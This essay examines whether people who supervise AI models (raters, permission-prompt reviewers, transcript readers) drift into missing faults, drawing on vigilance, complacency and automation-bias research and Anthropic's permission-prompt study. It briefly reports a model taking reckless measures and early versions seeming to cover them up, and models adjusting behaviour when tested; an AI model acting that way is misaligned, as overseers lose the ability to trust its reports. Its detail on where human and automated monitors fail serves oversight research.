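# Can AI models gradually capture the people who supervise them?

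## What would it mean for a model to capture its overseer?

People supervise AI models by rating their answers during training, attacking them before release, approving the actions they take on a computer, and reading records of what they did. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system's behaviour. An overseer is a person whose job includes judging, approving or correcting what a model does. The case for deploying powerful models depends partly on overseers noticing when something is wrong. Many overseers now deal with the same models throughout the working day, and that contact might gradually bias their judgement in the models' favour.

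A programmer might start using a coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files as well as write text. Before the agent runs a command, it asks the programmer for approval with a permission prompt. In the first week, the programmer reads every command and rejects several. Six months later, the programmer rejects almost none. The agent may have improved, the programmer may have stopped checking the commands, or both. It's impossible to tell which from the approval log, because each would produce the same long run of approvals.

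Plenty of programmers are in roughly this position. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent built on its Claude models, approve 97% of permission prompts and face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign of reflexive clicking. It may be right, but it also concedes that most of the commands are probably safe and routine, and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of those too. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they still sometimes disagree with it.

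### Who the overseers are

Raters compare or score a model's answers, and developers use the scores in training. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. That averages about 2,700 exchanges per person, though a few very heavy users probably raise the average. Most conversations were short, but the great majority of these people could talk freely with the model instead of only scoring a fixed set of answers, which gives the model more room to influence them.

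Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can find the faults first. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared the model with an earlier one, partly on requests that human red-teamers had devised. Auditors come from outside the company. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. This kind of contact is intense and adversarial, and it ends after a few weeks.

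Developers who approve an agent's actions have the steadiest contact with it. Mitchell and colleagues describe them as having a dual role, because they want the task finished but are also supposed to stop the agent if it goes wrong. Anthropic's own employees work this way. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude Code usually shows a person any shell command outside that person's list of allowed commands, but it rated this check as weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It wrote that this was probably because nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious, "leading to a low level of user caution". Most users had also switched on automatic approval for code changes and simple commands. Employees did report odd behaviour through other channels, and they were most inclined to do so in the first days with a new model. That could mean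 that a new model's faults are found quickly and are then no longer news, or that people stop noticing them.

A much smaller group reads flagged transcripts, the records of sessions that an automated monitor has picked out as suspicious. At Anthropic in February, a Claude model flagged on the order of 10,000 items a week, a second Claude model removed the common false alarms, and a summarising tool that also ran on Claude condensed the rest. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By April researchers were reading about 50 a week, according to Anthropic's risk assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, and staff had spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the models that score other models. So these researchers see a small sample, mostly of what Claude models have selected for them. Anthropic found that its automated supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic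 attacks, but it had not evaluated how well its human follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model.

Programmers and paid testers are numerous and easy to measure, while the researchers who read transcripts for signs of sabotage are few and hard to measure. These researchers know what they are looking for and don't need the agent to finish a task for them, so figures from programmers may overstate how careless they are. But they also encounter real faults very rarely, which Anthropic blames for the low caution of its other employees.

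### What counts as capture

Capture is a lasting shift of an overseer's judgement in the model's favour, caused by dealing with the model rather than by evidence about it. The word comes from regulatory capture, in which a public agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate.

Capture comes in degrees. In the mildest, the overseer misses faults they would have caught in their first week, though they may still believe, and say, that the model needs watching. In the next, the overseer trusts the model more than its record warrants, and so deliberately skips checks or drops a well-founded doubt because the model is usually right. In the most serious, the overseer takes the model's side by explaining away ambiguous evidence, arguing against restrictions, or treating criticism of the model as unfair to it. An overseer need not pass through these degrees in order. For example, a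 red-teamer could grow fond of a model and still keep finding its faults.

The word "lasting" excludes temporary effects such as fatigue. A reviewer who misses more errors at five in the afternoon but is sharp again the next morning is just tired. Errors still get through, and a team that works until five every day has a standing problem, but unlike capture, it would go away with rest.

Three tests help to tell capture from ordinary learning. The first is whether the change grows with exposure to the model. If a reviewer was lenient from the first day, or a whole department became lenient when a manager set a tighter deadline, the leniency has some other cause. Ideally, the test would compare similar people who had more or less contact with the model by chance, since those who stay with a tool for a year probably liked it to begin with.

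Another test is whether evidence of reliability explains the change. This test is harder to apply, because trust should rise when a model improves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Given those numbers, the staff may have been right to step in less.

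But success on ordinary tasks is weak evidence about rare disasters. Anthropic wrote that it used Mythos Preview with less frequent human interaction than earlier models because the model had proved so reliable. In the same passage, it described rare cases of the model taking reckless measures to finish a task, and of early versions seeming to cover this up. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a person has properly checked *n* independent actions and found no fault, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above about 3/*n*. After fifty clean checks, the fault rate could still be about 6%. After three thousand, it could still be about one in a thousand, which is a lot for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day. Only real checks count towards *n*. A reviewer who approved the last two thousand commands without checking them has learned very little beyond the fact that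 nothing visibly broke.

The remaining test is whether the change favours the model. A bored reviewer who starts making more mistakes, but rejects good work as often as they accept bad work, has become a worse reviewer without being captured. A reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything after one spectacular failure has also been changed by contact with the model, but this isn't capture either, because the change works against the model.

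The tests are difficult to apply to ordinary records, such as Anthropic's data on Claude Code users. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. This increase looks like a drift towards the model, but interruptions also increase with experience, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and are not necessarily giving up oversight. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). These users are watching whether the work gets done, and interruption rates do not show whether they would notice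 a harmful action that did not get in the way of the work.

None of the tests depends on what the model was trying to do. A model might try to win over its overseer, which would be worse, but a model with no aims regarding the overseer can have the same effect by being right nearly every time. A long series of harmless commands was enough to produce the low caution that Anthropic found among its employees. So a developer cannot rule out capture by showing that its model is honest, and finding a captured overseer is no evidence that the model is scheming.

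### Measuring an overseer's judgement

To find out whether an overseer has changed, someone has to know which outputs were faulty. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the overseer rejects. Both rates are needed, because an overseer who rejects everything has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from the study of radar, combines the two. It supposes that each command gives the reviewer an impression of wrongness, stronger or weaker. Sound commands produce impressions scattered in a bell curve around a low value, and faulty ones produce a similar curve around a higher value. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

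d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer objects to sound and faulty work equally often. The criterion is the point on the scale of wrongness at which the reviewer starts to object. It can be expressed as a distance above the centre of the curve for sound commands, which is −z(false-alarm rate).

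An experiment by Anthropic provides one of the two rates the formula needs, the hit rate. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and told them it was evaluating them, but not on what. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The hit rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate, so the ones below are invented to show what difference they would make.

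| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate (invented) | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.88 |
| Late, if false alarms stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.88 |
| Late, if false alarms fall too | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.58 |

If false alarms stayed at 3%, the testers had nearly lost the ability to tell a dangerous command from a safe one. If false alarms fell to 0.5%, they could tell them apart as well as before but had become much more reluctant to object. The drop in hit rate is the same in both cases, but the remedies would differ. People who no longer see the danger need rest or better information, while those who see it and let it pass need a reason to speak up.

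It is sensible for a reviewer to adopt a higher criterion, and so want more evidence before objecting, when errors really are rare and stopping the work is disruptive. By the 3/*n* rule, the testers' fifty harmless prompts were weak grounds for a higher criterion. Still, the experiment does not demonstrate capture. It covered single sessions, in a test environment where the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, and the people who reach fifty prompts may be the ones who click quickly. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check.

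### When the overseer could not judge the work unaided

All of this assumes that a careful person could recognise the fault. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise models whose work they could not judge unaided. Someone who cannot find the error in a long proof may still be able to follow two models arguing over one line of it, check a criticism written by another model, or check the proof in small pieces. The hope is that people can still judge work that has become too hard for them to do. These methods still depend on human judgement, because the verdict comes from a person or from a model trained on people's verdicts. A judge who has come to favour a model would therefore still favour it when using these methods, and the bias would be harder to detect because the judge would have no independent way to find out how often the model is right.

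*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines whether people will still be able to detect undesired AI behaviour by auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Taylor (2026) notes that this is a weaker notion than scalable oversight, which concerns whether the techniques can become robust enough to train superhuman systems. The team interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities, and reviewed the literature. It sorted what overseers can examine into four "surfaces": a model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes while working), its external actions, and its messages to other AI systems.

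UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems. But they depend on properties that may not last, such as models reasoning in readable text, and the team identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Some of these have begun, with frontier models increasingly recognising when they are being tested and adjusting their behaviour. The experts disagreed about how much overseers can achieve by monitoring a model's actions without seeing the reasoning behind them. Taylor describes this monitoring as a baseline that holds for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

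The four surfaces are all parts of the AI system and don't include the person who reads them, but the floor also needs a reader. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers approved commands that were clearly dangerous and displayed on the screen in plain text.

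## Does attention fade over a long review session?

The testers in Anthropic's permission-prompt study caught fewer dangerous commands when they had already answered many prompts. Psychologists have studied this kind of decline since the 1940s. They call it the vigilance decrement, meaning that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they monitor for them. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers who watched or listened for simple signals, such as a flash, a tone or an odd digit. Very little comes from people reading an AI model's output, so how far it applies to overseers depends on how similar the tasks are.

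### The clock test

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book.

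Mackworth published the results in 1948, and Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved round a blank white face, one step a second, and 12 times in 20 minutes it skipped a step. Volunteers had to report the skips, which made up about 1% of the movements. Some worked for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

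Detection fell after the first half-hour and stayed low. Shalev calls the fall drastic. The National Research Council chapter puts it at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of the two-hour session. In later experiments, detection usually stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the fall came in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, the fall could begin within the first few minutes.

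The loss was also easy to reverse. Volunteers who took the break recovered completely. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message. It came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Capture is lasting, so a loss that a rest or a phone call can undo doesn't qualify.

### Sensitivity, criterion or lapses?

An observer who starts reporting fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from the background (lower sensitivity) or may want more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces decades of argument over which of these happens. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that the criterion consistently became stricter and that this frequently explained the entire drop in detections. When sensitivity also fell, the decrease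 was about 20%.

By contrast, a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell over time in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. The average effect size was 0.73 and the median 0.55, measured relative to how much scores varied for reasons other than time.

The loss of sensitivity depended on the pace and the material. When observers compared a sight or sound with a standard they had to remember, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest pace, five events a minute, to about 1.0 at sixty. When they compared symbols, such as digits, that were all in view at once, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. A reviewer who reads a few commands a minute is nearer the slow end, which suggests little loss. However, a slow pace did not prevent the loss when observers had to compare symbols with something they remembered, as a reviewer does when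 checking a command against an instruction given an hour ago.

Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that many of the measured losses were spurious. If an observer who almost never raises a false alarm becomes stricter, hits fall but false alarms barely can, so the formula for d′ shows a loss of sensitivity that has not occurred. To test this, they had people watch a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in the names of other creatures as lures, which produced enough false alarms to measure. Comparing responses to the targets and lures showed that people had become stricter over time but were no worse at telling the two apart. Klein and Feltmate accept that the problem is real, but think it goes too far to reject sensitivity losses in every kind of vigilance task.

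A newer method varies the strength of the signal and plots detections against strength. If the curve becomes flatter over time, sensitivity has fallen, and if it shifts sideways, the criterion has moved. If people start to miss even the strongest signals, their attention has lapsed altogether. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method and found evidence for all three changes in 99 young adults. When other researchers applied it to a much larger dataset, they found evidence for lapses instead of lower sensitivity. McCarley and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, then found changes in the criterion, in lapses and in how people guessed during lapses, but not in sensitivity. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*,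 reached a similar conclusion with a different task.

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, a recent exception, reports a large fall in d′ over just 18 minutes among people who received no feedback. But lapses and very low false-alarm rates can distort d′, so this result is weaker evidence than the curves. The overall evidence has moved back towards Swets's view, with lapses added to it.

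### Why it happens

Some psychologists think that monitoring uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the observer can replace them. In support, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich et al., 2025) cites experiments in which harder tasks produced steeper declines and lack of sleep seemed to worsen the decline. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* adds experiments in which the decline was greater when a task used both spatial and verbal working memory than when it used only one. People also find these tasks tiring and stressful. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, early theories that attributed the decline to monotony couldn't explain this, but newer theories of mind wandering can.

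A phone message seems unlikely to help people whose mental resources had run out. Harder tasks also don't always produce steeper declines. The National Research Council chapter describes experiments in which people watched 6 to 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout.

The rival account is that people's minds drift to something more rewarding. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, introduce two sets of experiments in which greater motivation or interest reduced the decline in performance, as well as the growth in mind wandering and in the use of other media during the task. They take this as evidence against depletion. The results are good evidence that attention is partly under people's control, though motivated people might simply be using more of a limited supply.

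Another explanation is that people's expectations change during a session. At first they report more signals than there are. As they learn how rare signals are, they report fewer, until their reports roughly match the true rate, and so they also miss more. Klein and Feltmate describe Craig's (1978) analysis of 30 published studies, which strongly supported this account. In other experiments, people who had practised with frequent signals did better in a later test than people who had practised with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in that test.

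Klein and Feltmate think that several causes usually operate together. A reviewer's tiredness and boredom should mostly pass when the session ends, but the reviewer may come back the next morning still expecting to find nothing. This learned expectation is therefore the most likely of the three causes to last long enough to count as capture, though it would count only if it were stronger than the evidence about the model justified.

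### When faults are rare

Rarity also makes people miss things in tasks that don't involve a long watch. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search pictures for a target and varied how often one appeared. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. This task is more like reviewing permission prompts than the clock test is, because a searcher inspects one item at a time and decides when to move on.

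Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, notes that about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half were positive. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the special session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since a false alarm in the clinic means calling back a healthy woman, while one in a test session has no such consequence.

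Misses become much more common when targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI company's employees may review thousands of an agent's actions without meeting a malicious one, so their task is probably more like searching for the rarer items.

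People who expect to find nothing also search less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that there is nothing there. They find a smaller share of the targets and raise fewer false alarms. The equivalent for a programmer would be to glance at the first word of a command and click to approve it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that researchers have also found the effect in airport screeners and drivers, and that it has been hard to reduce.

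When examples of a vague category become rare, people may become stricter and start to count milder cases, a tendency known as prevalence-induced concept change. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts this with the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss rare targets more often, and examines the role of feedback. So a reviewer watching for a definite fault, such as a command that deletes a database, might become too lenient, while one watching for a loosely defined fault, such as "deceptive" behaviour, might become too strict.

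### The permission-prompt study

Anthropic's August 2026 study, which a research vendor helped to run, is the most direct test of whether people reviewing an AI agent's actions miss more as they go on. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic's automated check, a model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it had let through, so both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. As a second line of defence, the testers would have raised the total blocked only from 937 to 943.

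The check's catch rate stayed flat as sessions went on, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5%. If every tester had kept up the early rate, about 179 of them would have refused the command instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved it. The decline over the session therefore accounts for only about 4% of the 910 misses. Among testers who saw the command early, before they could have tired of the prompts, about 83% missed it.

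Something else must explain those early misses. The testers may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, while a chart caption reproduced by Willison, a programmer who wrote about the study, calls them "paid developers". Neither description shows how well they could read a shell command. They may also have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could hurt them.

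People may catch more threats when they know they are looking for them. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the developer of an informal browser game reports results from 40,000 plays in which people judged whether an agent's commands were safe. Players missed about a third of the threats, compared with 86% in Anthropic's study. The comparison is only suggestive, because the players chose to play and the commands were different. The developer also concedes that several commands were ambiguous, because their safety depended on details of a computer that players couldn't see.

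The decline from 17% to 5% may not mean that attention faded. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people at different points and doesn't track anyone's attention over time. Suppose that a fifth of the testers click quickly and catch 5% of dangerous commands at any point in a session, while the rest read more carefully and catch 20%. Together they would catch 17% early on. If only the quick clickers reached 50 prompts, the rate would drop to 5% without anyone's attention having changed. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers reached that point. It could have ruled this explanation out by giving everyone the same number of prompts and placing the dangerous one at random.

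The automated check's 89% figure also depends on the commands in the test. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The post says that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The 1,053 testers were evidently not reviewing carefully, so the study doesn't show how the check compares with careful reviewers.

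### What the missing false-alarm rate would reveal

The testers may have lost sensitivity, started to need stronger evidence before refusing a prompt, or stopped reading, and their hit rate alone can't show which. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes the same criticism of vigilance research in general. To use invented figures, if the testers wrongly refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout the session, they had lost most of their sensitivity, but if that share fell from 3% to 0.5%, only their threshold for refusing had risen.

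The research on lapses suggests another possibility, that the testers judged the prompts they read exactly as before but read fewer of them and approved the rest by reflex. Hits and false alarms would then shrink in the same proportion. As hits fell from 17% to 5%, false alarms would fall from 3% to about 0.9%, and d′ would drop from 0.93 to about 0.7. An analyst would see a modest loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion, though neither had changed on the prompts the testers read.

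If people approve prompts reflexively, without reading them, a clearer warning will do little, and it would make more sense to show fewer prompts. The vendor's logs might well settle whether this is happening, because the testers also answered many harmless prompts, and counting how many of those they refused would give the missing rate.

### Reading and talking

Overseers mostly read, so the most relevant laboratory tasks are those with symbols, where results are much less consistent than for lights and tones. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley call the earlier findings "wildly inconsistent" in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. In one experiment, people who had to apply a complicated rule to pairs of digits even improved over time.

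Their own experiment asked people to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, they saw four three-digit numbers representing activity on four servers, and they pressed a key if the numbers looked high enough to be malicious, as a fifth of the sets were. Among the 180 people whose data the researchers analysed, hits and false alarms hardly changed between the first and last four minutes of a 12-minute session. A statistical model of their answers suggested that lapses had risen from 5% to 7% of trials, but that people had also become more precise at estimating the numbers, which roughly cancelled the effect. This is somewhat reassuring for overseers whose work is reading. But 12 minutes is short, and most overseers will find faults in far fewer than one in five of the items they check.

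An overseer who talks with a model chooses what to ask and gets a new answer each time, so if boredom causes the decline in attention, conversation should slow it. If depleted mental resources cause it, hours of close discussion could be as tiring as watching a dull display, or more so. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, which deals with people monitoring automated cars, lists both under-stimulating tasks and sustained high workload among the conditions that researchers have linked to the decline.

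Conversation also gives the overseer a second task. In Mackworth's experiment, people waiting for the phone call detected fewer skips overall than people who only watched the clock, even though the message helped when it came. Similarly, someone debugging a program with a coding agent is attending to the bug, and may be alert and absorbed in the work but still miss an unrelated fault. There is little direct evidence on this. Anthropic's testers worked on code with an agent, but the study had no comparison group that only read the commands, so it can't show whether taking part made them more or less alert.

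## Why do people check a reliable system less?

Researchers who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s found that people soon catch fewer of a machine's failures when they have another task to do. They called this automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its risks warrant, usually after it has worked well. Automation bias is a closely related problem in which people accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

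The original experiments used volunteers at simulated flight controls. Their numbers won't apply to someone reading a model's output, but a programmer working alongside a coding agent has to divide their attention much as those volunteers did.

### Steady automation and a second task

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

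After about 20 minutes, the people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than the people using automation whose reliability varied. Some of the constant systems performed poorly throughout, so a good record may not fully explain the difference. People may also check a machine less once they think they know how it behaves.

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people caught the failures very efficiently however reliable the routine was. Mackworth's volunteers also only had to watch the clock, but they still missed more signals as time went on, so complacency and the vigilance decrement probably have partly different causes.

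Ordinary learning about which responses are needed may be enough to produce complacency, without laziness or pride. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of the operator based on networks of simple connected units. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the effects of making the task more complex and of occasionally handing control back to the operator.

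### Errors of omission and commission

A person who relies on a machine can make an error of omission by missing what the machine misses, or an error of commission by following its wrong recommendation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied both in "Does Automation Bias Decision-making?" Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented their paper as a warning about cockpit design. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

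Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. A hundred events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, needed a response. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

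The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct notice of about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They still relied on it heavily, so an overseer's stated trust in a model may be a poor guide to how much they check it. Beliefs about reliability that build up over months could affect checking differently. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

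The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. Skitka's averages imply that they got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer right on the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid was therefore a net benefit if every event matters equally, but not if a mistake on one of those 12 events is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. People who oversee AI models are often there to catch rare faults that would do many times more harm than an ordinary mistake.

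Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 more students, some working alone and some in pairs. A second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation. Telling students that they *must* check, rather than that they could, did not reliably help either. Students who learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 under the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so a second overseer with no other task might be more useful.

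In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey brought together research on complacency, usually treated as a failure to monitor, and automation bias, usually treated as a failure of decision-making. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Someone who hasn't looked at the gauges has nothing to check the machine's advice against, so the same lapse can lead them to follow bad advice (an error of commission). Attention can also lapse when a person looks straight at a gauge but doesn't take in that it contradicts the machine. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices.

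### When is a check worth making?

In these experiments, every failure that a person misses counts against them. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may be a badly designed system (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on an aviation safety site). Someone with several things to watch can't watch them all at once, so even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some failures. To prove that a person checked too little, one would therefore have to know how much checking was worth doing, not just that they missed a failure.

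A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that a check costs $50 and finds half of all errors, and that each error would cost $10,000. If 2% of outputs contain an error, a check saves $100 on average and is worth making. If the model improves until only 0.5% do, a check saves $25 and is a waste of money. The table adds two more invented cases.

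| | p | d | L | Average saving | Worth $50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 0.5 | $10,000 | $100 | Yes |
| Improved model | 0.5% | 0.5 | $10,000 | $25 | No |
| Original model, reviewer recognises few errors | 2% | 0.1 | $10,000 | $20 | No |
| Improved model, errors more harmful | 0.5% | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $2,500 | Yes |

Complacency means checking less than this rule requires. A programmer who reads fewer commands as an agent improves may be following the rule exactly. A reviewer who gives up on code they can't understand may be too, although their employer still has a problem. Telling the reviewer to try harder would achieve little. The employer would do better to raise d by finding someone who understands the code or by making it easier to follow.

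The rule is hard to apply because the reviewer doesn't know p. In the first two cases above, checking stops being worthwhile when p falls below 1%. By the 3/*n* rule, a reviewer would need to check 300 outputs properly and find no errors to be 95% confident that p is that low. People often rely on far less evidence. Aerossurance describes a team of railway workers near Doncaster, in England, who walked back from a job safely while trains were running, assumed they could do the same after lunch, and had a near miss. A reviewer who stops checking also stops learning whether p has risen, for instance because the developer has updated the model, so an occasional check is worth somewhat more than the formula suggests.

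The reviewer spends the time and effort c, but the loss L may fall on an employer, a customer or the public. A reviewer can therefore act rationally in their own interest and still check too little to protect everyone else. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* mentions a paper arguing that paying someone to supervise an AI system gets more and more expensive as the system becomes more accurate. One possible reason is that when errors are rare, a supervisor who isn't really checking is rarely found out.

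Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers checked well when they had nothing else to do, as the rational account predicts, since checking then didn't distract them from other tasks. The behavior of Skitka's students is harder to explain this way. They knew that the gauges were always right, and thought that the aid was wrong almost a fifth of the time. They also didn't obviously gain anything by not looking, because they followed the moving target no better than the students without the aid. However, they were taking part for course credit and faced no penalty for mistakes.

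Bagheri and Jamieson tried to settle the matter in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the best way for a person to divide their glances in a flight simulation with one automated task, and compared it with what people had done in an earlier experiment. In their model, unlike the simple rule above, the best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. People whose automation was consistently highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the others, which looks like complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and growing complacency should have made it less efficient. So there is good laboratory evidence that people miss more failures when they have a reliable machine and another task, but weaker evidence on whether they check too little given everything else they have to do.

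### Silent defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the work of an overseer. In it, 36 people completed six short Python programming tasks with the help of a coding agent. The participants were aged 19 to 35, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. They had to get the agent's code through a set of automatic checks before handing it in, and could also read, edit or test the code, or ask the agent about it. They were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

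Participants had two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task. For another, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. For the third, the code had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers varied the order between participants and showed them their results after the first round.

Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 first-round tasks (27.8%) and 18 of 35 second-round tasks (51.4%). The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the averages depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

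The other 43 cases were over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. In 34 of them (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants had succeeded. Seeing their first-round results didn't make their confidence noticeably more accurate.

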